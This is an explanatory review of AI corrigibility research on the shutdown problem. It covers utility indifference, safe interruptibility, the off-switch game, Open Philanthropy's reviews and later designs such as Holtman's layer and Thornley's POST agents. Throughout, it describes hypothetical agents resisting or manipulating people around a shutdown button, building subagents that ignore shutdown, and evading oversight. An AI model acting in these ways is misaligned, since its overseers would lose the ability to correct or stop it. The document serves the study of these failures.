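Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem of managing the news, but they left the details to later work. In conditional reasoning, the agent averages over the cases in which nobody presses the button. In counterfactual reasoning, it works out what would happen if something outside its world held the button up, whatever the coin did. With the arm in place and the button held up, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If building the arm lowers utility at all, the agent won't build it.

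Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor turned the idea into a decision rule, defined in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The agent looks for an action that would be best if the button were cut off from its usual causes and pressed with a fixed probability, equal to the one that action actually produces. Sometimes only a random mixture of actions meets this condition.

The rule makes the agent ignore warnings that the button will be pressed. In an example from the discussion of the post, a coin lands, the agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. Making paperclips after heads and staples after tails would bring 2.5 on average. The agent always makes paperclips, which brings 1.5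 on average, because it calculates as if the coin had no connection with the button. One participant wanted an agent that notices people preparing to shut it down, concludes that its goal is probably wrong and starts limiting the damage, but an agent following this rule can't do that.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a hidden mechanism that imitates outside intervention on the button. Very rarely the mechanism holds the button up, equally rarely it forces the button down, and otherwise the button works normally. The agent cares only about the rare cases, where pushing has no effect, so the agent has no reason to touch the button. But it also acts as if people's wish to press the button did not affect whether the button goes down, so anyone with accurate beliefs can offer it bets that it will accept and lose.

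The other problem the post raises seems worse. If people push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent with bombs. The agent cares about exactly those cases, so it has a reason to keep people from resisting, perhaps by manipulating them. Telling people not to react when the button fails would not easily rule this out.

Christiano had made a similar point in a comment on Armstrong's post *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), which proposed defining counterfactuals by a random event that the AI can't influence. Christiano expected that if a button that almost always works failed, people would panic and turn the machine off anyway. He also warned that an agent reasoning from an extremely unlikely premise may come to believe very strange things, and he preferred counterfactuals that are reasonably likely to occur.

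Another repair changes when the compensation is calculated. A reader of *Why corrigibility is hard and important* described Bob, who earns more the sooner he reaches Tower Bridge. If Alice presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. A device then compares his expected travel times to the two places from wherever he is and adjusts his pay. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 for the ten-minute delay. In the coin example, compensation calculated after the toss would be 0 for tails, and the agent would gain nothing from the arm.

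The reader thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two goals. It seems to remove the incentive to manage the news, if the calculation includes every piece of news that the agent could tie to the button. But by the reader's account, Bob won't accept even a second's delay to take a route that passes near both places in case Alice presses the button. This is the same result as Theorem 6, and an agent of this kind would still write construction software that ignores the button.

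### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong's own version compares a button press whose signal gets through with one whose signal is blocked by a random event. Fallenstein worked out that, before a press, such an agent acts as if the signal could never get through. It gives the tiny chance of a blocked signal all the weight that belongs to the signal getting through.

If the agent can't influence the random event, Fallenstein saw no way for it to manage the news, though this was not proven. If it can influence the event, the lottery trick works again. The agent makes sure somebody presses the button, then arranges for the signal to fail only if it wins the lottery.

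Even an agent with no influence over the event will take terrible bets. Suppose the signal gets through 999,999 times in a million and the agent owns 100 points' worth of assets. It offers a businessperson a bet in which it has its own button pressed, then pays 100 if the signal gets through and collects 1,000 if the signal fails. The agent calculates that it is certain to win 1,000, but on average it loses almost exactly 100. It also causes its button to be pressed, which Requirement 3 forbids.

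Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version avoids the failure over subagents but still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs. The second claim agrees with Fallenstein's analysis, but the first is hard to reconcile with the formula, which also subtracts the expected value of the new goal. With the construction figures, software that ignores the button is again worth 10 after a press, and software that halts is worth 9.99. In this form, at least, Armstrong's version avoids managing the news but not the failure over subagents.

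Acting on a false belief can also be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke listed "effective disbelief" among the aims of indifference methods. They proved that if an agent has no influence over an event's probability, acting as if the event were impossible produces exactly the same behavior as having accurate beliefs and a reward that is constant whenever the event happens.

In the concert venue example, a human checks the age of one guest in a hundred. If the robot's rewards count only for guests whom a human checks, and it can't tell beforehand who they will be, it acts as if every guest will be checked. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. This false belief does no harm there because the robot only hands out wristbands and drinks, but it becomes harmful when the agent can also gamble with its assets.

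### Whether another combination would do better

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether these failures affect every utility function that makes an agent maximise U_N until a press and U_S afterwards, including those that combine U_N and U_S in more complicated ways than adding f. Fallenstein answered that the question is either trivial or not yet precise. If "maximise U_N until a press" means what it means in Theorem 5, it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation, so any other utility function that meets the condition produces the same choices and failures. If it means something else, someone must first define it, and no theorem can settle which definition is acceptable.

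*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* addresses the second possibility with two conditions that an agent might have to meet. The first is that the agent won't accept a result that is worse whether or not the button is pressed, merely to change the chance of a press. The post treats this as a consequence of Requirements 2 and 3. The second, drawn from Requirement 5, is that when two actions lead to the same chance of a press, the agent takes the one with the higher expected U_N.

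The proof replaces the button with a war between Northland and Southland. An agent should be indifferent to who wins, and it can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier persuades kings to surrender, so the country he visits wins one time in ten. A winning bet pays 1, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
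|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

With the courier bound for Northland, the agent must bet on Southland, because that brings 0.8 instead of 0.1. But sending the Southland bet to Southland is better by 0.1 whoever wins, so an agent that doesn't care who wins must prefer to send it there. With the courier bound for Southland, the agent must bet on Northland, because that now brings 0.8 instead of 0.1. Sending the Northland bet to Northland is also better by 0.1 whoever wins, which returns the agent to where it started. Any agent that meets both conditions therefore has circular preferences.

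The agent that Soares and colleagues designed avoids the circularity by accepting bad bets. The post describes a sealed bet, opened long after the shutdown decision, that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. A paperclip-maximising agent with the correction term accepts the bet even when a press is almost certain.

One commenter doubted that designers should want the condition about equal chances of a press. An AI asked to raise human intelligence could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that works sooner and makes people love the AI too much to shut it down. If neither plan leaves any real chance of a press, the condition favours the virus. This is a good objection because it shows that a formal version of Requirement 5 can clash with corrigibility even when the button has no real chance of being pressed. The post concludes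 that a workable design has to break at least one of the conditions, preferably in a limited way that designers understand in advance.

### How much to pay to stay stoppable

The result in Theorem 6 comes from the demand that the agent behave exactly like a maximiser of U_N until the button is pressed, not from the particular formula. Such a maximiser would take the extra 0.01 for software that ignores the button, so the agent must take it too. Soares and colleagues concluded that this demand directly opposes Requirement 4. If the agent should instead maximise U_N only "otherwise", as Requirement 5 says, somebody has to decide how much U_N it should give up to keep its machines stoppable.

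One answer is to drop f, so that the agent uses U_N without a press and U_S after one. With the construction figures, it writes the halt as long as it puts the chance of a press above about one in 100,000, because the halt is worth 1,000 points after a press and writing it loses only 0.01. At a 1% chance, it would give up roughly 10 points, the project's whole value, to write the halt. But this agent gets 9.99 without a press and 0 with one, so it has a strong incentive to prevent the press.

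How much the agent will give up for its subagents' shutdown buttons also depends on the wrong things. It rises and falls with the scale of U_S, which the designers chose, and with the agent's estimate of how likely people are to stop it. An agent that is sure nobody will ever want to stop it will give up nothing for these buttons, and a badly mistaken agent may be that sure.

Carey asked only that the system have no incentive to remove or ignore its shutdown module, and "some small incentive" to keep it around, even when much else in the system is wrong. He thought such a system could quite feasibly be described in the framework he was using. With a small incentive, the agent wouldn't spend its resources endlessly rechecking its button, but a large enough gain from leaving the button out would outweigh the incentive. The 2015 requirements don't specify how large the incentive should be.

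### What a safe shutdown is

All of this assumes that designers already have U_S. Soares and colleagues knew this was unrealistic because a safe shutdown gets harder to define as the agent sets more things in motion, as in their example of a half-finished building.

U_S can't depend only on whether the original hardware is off. It must also penalize the agent for building a successor that keeps working, so it has to take into account what the agent did before the button press as well as after. An agent in charge of dangerous materials should presumably also make them safe before it stops, but a rule that requires this is open to what Bostrom called "perverse instantiation", in which an agent satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its makers never wanted. For example, an agent told to leave nothing dangerous behind might keep itself running for years to track down every drum of solvent,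 including those it was never in charge of.

Utility indifference would fail even with a perfect U_S. The agent would know exactly what a safe shutdown involves, but because f cancels U_S until the button is pressed, it would do nothing beforehand to make one possible. A perfect way of combining the functions would also be of little use if U_S let the agent shut down with the cranes still swinging. Designers need to solve both problems, which were still open in 2015.

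### Giving up utility maximisation

Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet the requirements. They expected managing the news to be easier to fix than the subagent failure, since making up for whatever the agent loses in a shutdown is central to how indifference works. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation entirely, but didn't know what could replace it.

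*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a more specific reason to look elsewhere. A useful agent can't be indifferent between shutdown and each of two outcomes it values differently. So if it is to use no resources to influence the button, it must have gaps in its preferences, where it neither prefers one outcome to another nor is indifferent between them. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can't have such gaps, because its utility function gives every outcome a number. Some later designs start by allowing these gaps.

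Christiano objected to the approach more broadly in a comment on Arbital's entry. He had understood the reason for studying corrigibility to be a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knew how to model, and he thought utility indifference treated only some of the symptoms of lacking it. The objection to the technique is fair because its agent never considers that U_N might be wrong, though Soares and colleagues had offered the button only as a toy problem.

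## How academic AI and machine learning received the paper

Soares and colleagues presented the shutdown button as a toy problem, and other researchers soon posed similar ones. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* asked how a machine that learns from experience could avoid learning to dodge its operator's interventions. Later that year, *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, asked when a robot would have an incentive to preserve a person's ability to turn it off. Both questions have neat answers, partly because the researchers set aside some of the difficulties of the 2015 problem.

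### A workshop paper and its citations

"Corrigibility" appeared as a workshop paper, a modest kind of publication, at the first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics. Walsh (2015) collected the workshop's papers in a technical report, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. One speaker's account of the day, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), describes an attempt to bring together people ranging from those asking how society should use AI to those trying to make machines behave ethically. "Corrigibility" was closer to the second group's work, but it assumed that the builders would get the machine's values wrong.

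The earliest citations came from MIRI and its collaborators. Russell and LaVictoire adopted the paper's definition for their Berkeley proposal, and Taylor cited the paper in MIRI's machine-learning agenda. Machine-learning researchers outside MIRI began citing it in 2016. Philosophers took up the problem later. One of them, Thorstad, disputed how others had used the paper's argument.

The nearest thing to a dated count is Holtman's literature survey from the summer of 2019, which he described in a forum thread titled *Question*. He used Google Scholar to find papers that cited "Corrigibility", added other searches and literature overviews, and got a list of about 60. He then removed papers that only mentioned corrigibility among related work or described the problem without contributing towards a solution. He was surprised that only a few were left.

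The 60 papers include some found through the other searches, so the figure isn't a citation total. It does suggest that after four and a half years the formal literature consisted of dozens of papers, most of which mentioned the problem only in passing. Holtman found more discussion on blogs and forums than he could read. He thought that formal work had picked up a little since his search.

### Safe interruptibility

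Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, who wrote "Corrigibility" with three others, wrote a paper on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. MIRI announced the paper in June 2016 as work on error-tolerant agent designs, the part of its agenda that included corrigibility.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry but accidentally changed its task.

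Orseau and Armstrong's remedy was to treat an interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour, not in its surroundings. The designers write a rule for when to interrupt, such as when an operator sends a signal by remote control, and an interruption policy, such as stopping the robot or moving it back from a cliff. When the rule calls for an interruption, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. The learning algorithm treats the interruption as if the agent had decided to behave differently for a while.

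Here θ is the chance that a press of the button works, not the chance that someone presses it. θ has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stopped at the same spot would never learn what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong required θ to rise towards 1 over time.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own policy becomes as good as the best policy for an agent that nobody will ever interrupt again. The comparison starts from whatever situation past interruptions have left the agent in. An agent that collects as much reward as it can, interruptions included, doesn't meet this definition. In the proof, one action brings a reward of 1 but leads to a place where an interruption may force the agent to take an action that brings no reward. A second action brings 0.9 and keeps the agent where it can't be interrupted. Each later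 reward counts half as much as the one before, so always taking the first action is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. Always taking the second is worth 1.8, so the agent chooses it and avoids being interrupted.

Whether a real learning algorithm has this fault depends on how it updates its estimates of what actions are worth. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of these estimates for each action in each situation. After every step, they revise the estimate for the action just taken, using the reward plus the estimated worth of a next action. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes.

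Suppose the warehouse robot has gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and an interruption is worth 0. The table shows the credit each algorithm gives to the decision to go out, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

| What happens outside | Q-learning | Sarsa | Modified Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot carries a box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone interrupts it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, with rain half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

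Sorting is worth 0.6, so Sarsa teaches the robot to stay indoors and Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided that the environment is finite and the agent can reach any situation from any other and keeps exploring. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced.

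They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent. In the proof, the chance that a press works after t steps is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, a press would still fail about 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million.

Orseau and Armstrong traced the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown to Omohundro and Bostrom, and offered this agent as a counter-example. It is a weak one, because Omohundro expected agents to resist unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency, as this agent's designers did.

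Orseau and Armstrong's paper shares the aim of Requirements 2 and 3, that the agent should neither prevent interruptions nor seek them. It credits Armstrong's compensatory rewards as a first attempt at the problem, and Soares and colleagues with extending the idea to a large class of agents. Its own method pays no compensation, but it aims for the behaviour described in Theorem 5 of "Corrigibility", in which the agent acts as if nobody will press the button. The warehouse robot, for example, keeps going out in the rain.

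Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had written a correct reward function and asked only how to stop interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. This left out Soares and colleagues' reason for wanting a button, which was that U_N might be wrong. Safe interruptibility also has no counterpart to Requirement 4. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to keep its receiver working or to install one in a machine it builds.

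In *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, Armstrong (2016) defined corrigibility as safe value change, meaning that the agent wants neither to avoid nor to trigger changes to its values. He defined interruptibility as safe policy change, which leaves the agent's values unchanged. LessWrong's *Interruptibility* entry, which Yudkowsky last edited in February 2017, describes interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility, viewed from a machine learning perspective.

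Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every learning algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible. They named policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, as an open case. The question matters for current systems because developers now commonly train language models with related methods. Orseau and Armstrong also had no solution for scheduled interruptions. If a robot stops every night at two o'clock for an hour, its owner wants it to accept the stop and prepare for it, but an agent that acts as if the stop won't happen can't prepare.

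More than 100 media articles mentioned the work, according to Stuart Armstrong's profile page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, modeled the question of whether an AI would have a reason to resist shutdown as a game between a person, H, and a robot, R. People had mostly argued about this question informally. Some writers thought an AI would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, while others agreed with Omohundro that it would have a reason to resist with almost any goal.

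The robot is considering a plan, a, that is worth U_a to the person. Its aim is to maximise the person's utility, but it isn't sure what U_a is. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person, which yields U_a.
- It can tell the person about the plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U_a, or switches it off, which yields 0.
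- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Let π(U_a) be the probability that the person lets a plan of that worth go ahead. The robot's incentive to leave the off switch alone is what it expects from waiting, minus what it expects from the better of its other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad.

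| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Acts at once | Asks a person who never errs | Asks a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A person who never errs stops every bad plan and no good ones, so asking is never worse than acting. Theorem 1 of the paper states the general result that, with a rational person, Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision is free information, which can't hurt a rational agent that is able to ignore it.

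The last column gives the results when the person sometimes makes mistakes. The robot that is 60% sure still asks, but the robot that is 95% sure would lose 1.5 points by asking, so it bypasses the person. With these payoffs, asking is better than acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's probability that the plan is bad. A robot that is certain learns nothing by asking, and by the paper's first corollary it will defer only to a perfectly rational person.

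Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a more realistic kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. Their person lets a plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U_a/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. A plan worth nothing gets through half the time, and one worth 3β gets through about 95% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U_a follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

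Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the person's approval rises as plans get better, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If lightning triggered the switch, approval wouldn't depend on the plan and only the loss would remain. The robot has a reason to keep the switch when it is uncertain enough and the person is discerning enough that the gain exceeds that loss. The authors gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

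In the group's simulations, the robot was most useful to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to ask but made it worse at choosing, especially when it had more plans to choose from. The group expected that creating incentives for oversight would get harder as an AI system's decisions became more complex.

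Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem. In their summary of the 2015 finding, designers can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Their game helps explain why. In "Corrigibility", a press changes which utility function applies, but the agent learns nothing from it about whether U_N was right. If the off-switch robot also learned nothing from a press, waiting would be worth a mixture of U_a and 0, which can never exceed the larger of the two, so the robot would have no positive reason to keep the switch.

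The result rests on uncertainty about the goal, which Soares and colleagues had called insufficient for corrigibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later the case where the robot's model is wrong. They also noted that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

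The game leaves out several parts of the 2015 problem. The robot reports its plan honestly, so the game doesn't cover a robot that makes a bad plan look good. The game also has no subagents, and it ends after one decision, whereas Soares and colleagues worried about an agent that behaves well until people stop watching.

*The Off-Switch Game* led to a small literature. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates the game so that nature moves first and sets the value of the robot's plan. It stresses the same trade-off as the original, in which a robot that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer, and one that is too unsure is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates preferences to the robot, which uses them to estimate the person's utilities. The robot again has no reason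 to disable the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. The paper proposes a repeated version of the game as a next step, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also listed sequential decisions as future work eight years earlier.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

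In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI and explained at length why it wasn't giving more. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received (MIRI 2016).

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. The reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who had been hired by FHI to work on AI safety before he joined Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

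The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This prediction makes the verdict harder to interpret, but it also means MIRI had no quick way to show outsiders the value of its work.

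None of the five results was about corrigibility. Four concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned systems that reason about themselves. MIRI classed all five as highly reliable agent design, which Soares and Fallenstein had separated from error tolerance in the agenda. The review's judgement on progress therefore doesn't cover "Corrigibility", which was also too old to qualify.

The judgement on relevance covered the agenda's problems as a whole, and the advisers generally didn't think that solving them would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The language models that researchers now test for shutdown resistance are products of deep learning, so AI has so far developed in the way the advisers thought least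 favourable to MIRI's approach. However, Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

In its review, Open Philanthropy also suggested one reason for the cool reception elsewhere. It believed, though it documented no cases, that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. But it credited MIRI with an important part in publicising and sharpening the problem when few others paid attention to it.

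A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant, $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives the main reason: a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on the balance of advice, but it now thought the case much stronger that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable. Corrigibility was not among the stated reasons for either grant.

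### Systems without a written utility function

A common objection to the 2015 paper resembles the advisers' doubt about deep learning. The paper's agent has a utility function that its designers wrote and can edit, but nobody can point to which of a trained neural network's many weights hold its goal. If such a network doesn't maximise anything, theorems about maximisers may not apply to it.

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark replied that the argument for shutdown resistance requires only that an agent behave much as it would if it were maximising some function, whether designers specified that function, training instilled it or it emerged unplanned. Researchers have formal measures of how well a candidate function fits an agent's behaviour. Clark also cited mathematical work that relaxes the assumption of a perfect maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a broad class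 of decision-makers, not only optimal ones, tend to seek situations that keep their options open. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that has learned one of the many goals consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Clark cautioned that a good fit shows that some function describes the behaviour, not that the function is the agent's goal. The result on learned goals is a formal argument, not an experiment, and it assumes that training produces some kind of goal. Clark thinks it is still an open question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. The argument does not apply to an agent whose preferences are circular or leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

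The reply is a better defence of the paper's premise than of its proposed solution. A trained system could have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody had written down its goal, but utility indifference still requires a utility function that designers can edit. Safe interruptibility suits trained systems better in this respect because it changes the learning rule, not the goal.

### How the word changed

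Soares and colleagues presented their definition of corrigibility as a minimum, and later writers used parts of it or added to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used "corrigible" for agents that let people switch them off. Holtman (2019) used it for agents that don't resist authorised changes to their utility function.

In a 2017 post also called "Corrigibility", Christiano said he was using the word "in the broadest possible sense". His requirements are mostly about actively helping people, and none of them resembles the five requirements for the shutdown button. In 2020, Alex Turner, the researcher behind the work on keeping options open, tried to bring the community back to one definition, under which a corrigible AI "literally lets us correct it" by modifying its policy and doesn't manipulate people.

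| Source | What a corrigible agent does |
|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive, repairs safety measures, keeps its successors correctable |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Lets people switch it off |
| Armstrong, 2016 | Neither avoids nor triggers changes to its values |
| Christiano, 2017 | Actively helps people |
| Holtman, 2019 | Doesn't resist authorised changes to its utility function |
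| Turner, 2020 | Lets people modify its policy and doesn't manipulate them |

Turner's version is the closest to the original, but it drops repair and successors, which the five requirements cover only in part. Turner also found it useful not to think of corrigibility as a single quality that an agent has or lacks. Holtman made a similar point in 2021 with the example of an agent that asks excellent questions to help people work out what they want, but refuses every change to its own goal. This agent would score well on corrigibility in Christiano's sense but badly in Holtman's.

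Holtman called the spread of meanings "linguistic entropy" and mostly stopped using the word in technical papers, except as a keyword when discussing related work. In the thread about the 2019 search, Holtman reported that several other authors were avoiding it too. Some wrote about "reward tampering" instead, and Russell used "the problem of control" in a 2019 book. A search for the word "corrigibility" therefore misses some of the work on the problem.

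The most damaging change in the term's meaning is that many authors, as Holtman noticed, call an agent corrigible if it obeys a shutdown instruction, even if it has manipulated people so that they are less likely to send one. The parcel program that used the careful courier while its owner watched would count as corrigible under this definition. The low rates of non-compliance in the ShutdownMod trials are also evidence of corrigibility only in this weaker sense.

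Recent writers define corrigibility differently. A March 2025 version of LessWrong's wiki entry makes not interfering with correction the main requirement. It treats rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button as part of a stronger form that designers might not want, whereas the 2015 list included repairing the button among its minimum requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also from 2025, uses the narrower shutdown requirements as its definition.

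In August 2026, Clark kept the concern about manipulation and made it central. An agent correctly given the goal of human welfare has no reason to harm people, but it may still gain by making them less likely to overrule it, which it can do without hurting anyone. Clark observed that corrigibility researchers had already listed non-manipulation as a requirement but had not worked out what an agent would lose by violating it.

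## Later designs measured against the five requirements

The meaning of "corrigible" has changed over time, but designers still test their work against the five requirements as Soares and colleagues wrote them. Several have claimed that their designs meet most or all of the five. Their proofs depend on assumptions about the agent, its surroundings or the person who controls the shutdown button, and critics have mostly questioned those assumptions rather than the mathematics.

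### A safety layer for any maximiser

In 2019, Holtman claimed to meet all five requirements with a layer that designers could add to any utility maximiser. His test case was the car-factory program that lobbies over when people end petrol production. In one simulation without the layer, each lobbying action could delay the button press by one and a half steps, and nobody pressed the button in 25 steps.

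Holtman took from Armstrong the idea that an agent can calculate its own compensation when people press the button. If ten steps remain at that point, the factory would have earned 200 points from petrol cars and will now earn 100 from electric ones, so the layer adds 100. If the program had lobbied for an extra step of petrol production, the layer would have added only 90. The program gains nothing by lobbying and loses the car it could have built instead.

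Holtman's model treats the agent's hardware, the machines it builds and the people around it as parts of one physical world, so the agent could in principle rewrite or dismantle the layer. He proved that the layer still works as intended in his "non-hostile" universes, where no force is strong enough to break it.

Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read the paper, wrote on a forum that he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Alex Turner, who had read about six pages, objected in more detail. He thought Holtman had shown that an agent has a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations. The proof assumes that designers can identify the event "someone pressed the button" in the agent's model of the world. Turner asked how a powerful agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from the button would tell a person pressing it from a rock falling on it.

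Holtman replied that he had only promised a result with stated conditions. He thought his critics wanted proof of perfect safety under all circumstances, which nobody can supply, while he offered methods that leave a low but non-zero risk. Existing systems recognise stop signals reliably, and developers can test a learned system and then keep it in the conditions they tested. He advised against building a system that rebuilds its whole way of reasoning. Turner doubted that people would survive testing a very capable system, or could stop the world from changing afterwards.

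Holtman is right that every proof needs conditions. But the systems he advised against building resemble the ones that worried Soares and colleagues, and Requirement 4 matters most for those systems.

### Control defined by behaviour

In *Human Control*, Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind grouped Holtman's work with utility indifference and did not count it as a solution. They partly disagreed with Holtman about the test, since they used the informal definition, which includes honesty and repair, rather than the five formal requirements he used.

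Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after being told to stop. Carey and Everitt called an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person asks for a shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than stopping it. The agent has to make sure of this, so it can't hide the reasons to stop it.
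- Caution: stopping the agent never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

Without the last condition, an agent could be honest and obedient and still make itself so indispensable that nobody could turn it off without serious harm.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent doesn't harm the person on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, it does, and caution puts the result at or above the baseline. If the person lets the agent continue, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which is at or above the baseline.

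Shutdown instructability covers Requirements 1 and 4 but only part of Requirement 2. It rules out deceit, threats and withheld information as ways to avoid shutdown, but an agent that cures cancer could still manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, because the person would be better off overall. It doesn't cover Requirement 3, because a vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and the agent may have manipulated them into doing so. It also doesn't require useful work, since a cautious agent that always shuts down would qualify.

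Carey and Everitt also defined a weak form, in which the agent has to obey only the requests that people actually make. A parcel program that never gives its owner a reason to stop it satisfies the weak form even if nobody ever connected its stop button. The full form also requires the button to work in cases that never come up.

Utility indifference can secure at most the weak form. An indifferent agent obeys any press of the shutdown button that reaches it, provided that it can still stop everything it has started, but it has no reason to keep the button working or the person well informed. "Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" also proposes a new algorithm, which depends on the designers being able to estimate the person's vigilance and caution. Both are defined by what is good for the person, so estimating them brings back some of the difficulty of specifying values that a shutdown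 button was supposed to avoid.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's theorems describe when an agent will try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, and they assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes. He proposed building agents that can't. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines a condition called POST, short for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

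This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two prizes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. Thornley illustrates a lack of preference with a person who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with the chips to plain mint. No improvement is large enough to make a POST-agent prefer one length of life to another. If it cares only about making paperclips, it prefers the life with more paperclips among lives of equal length, but even a million extra paperclips don't make it prefer a longer life.

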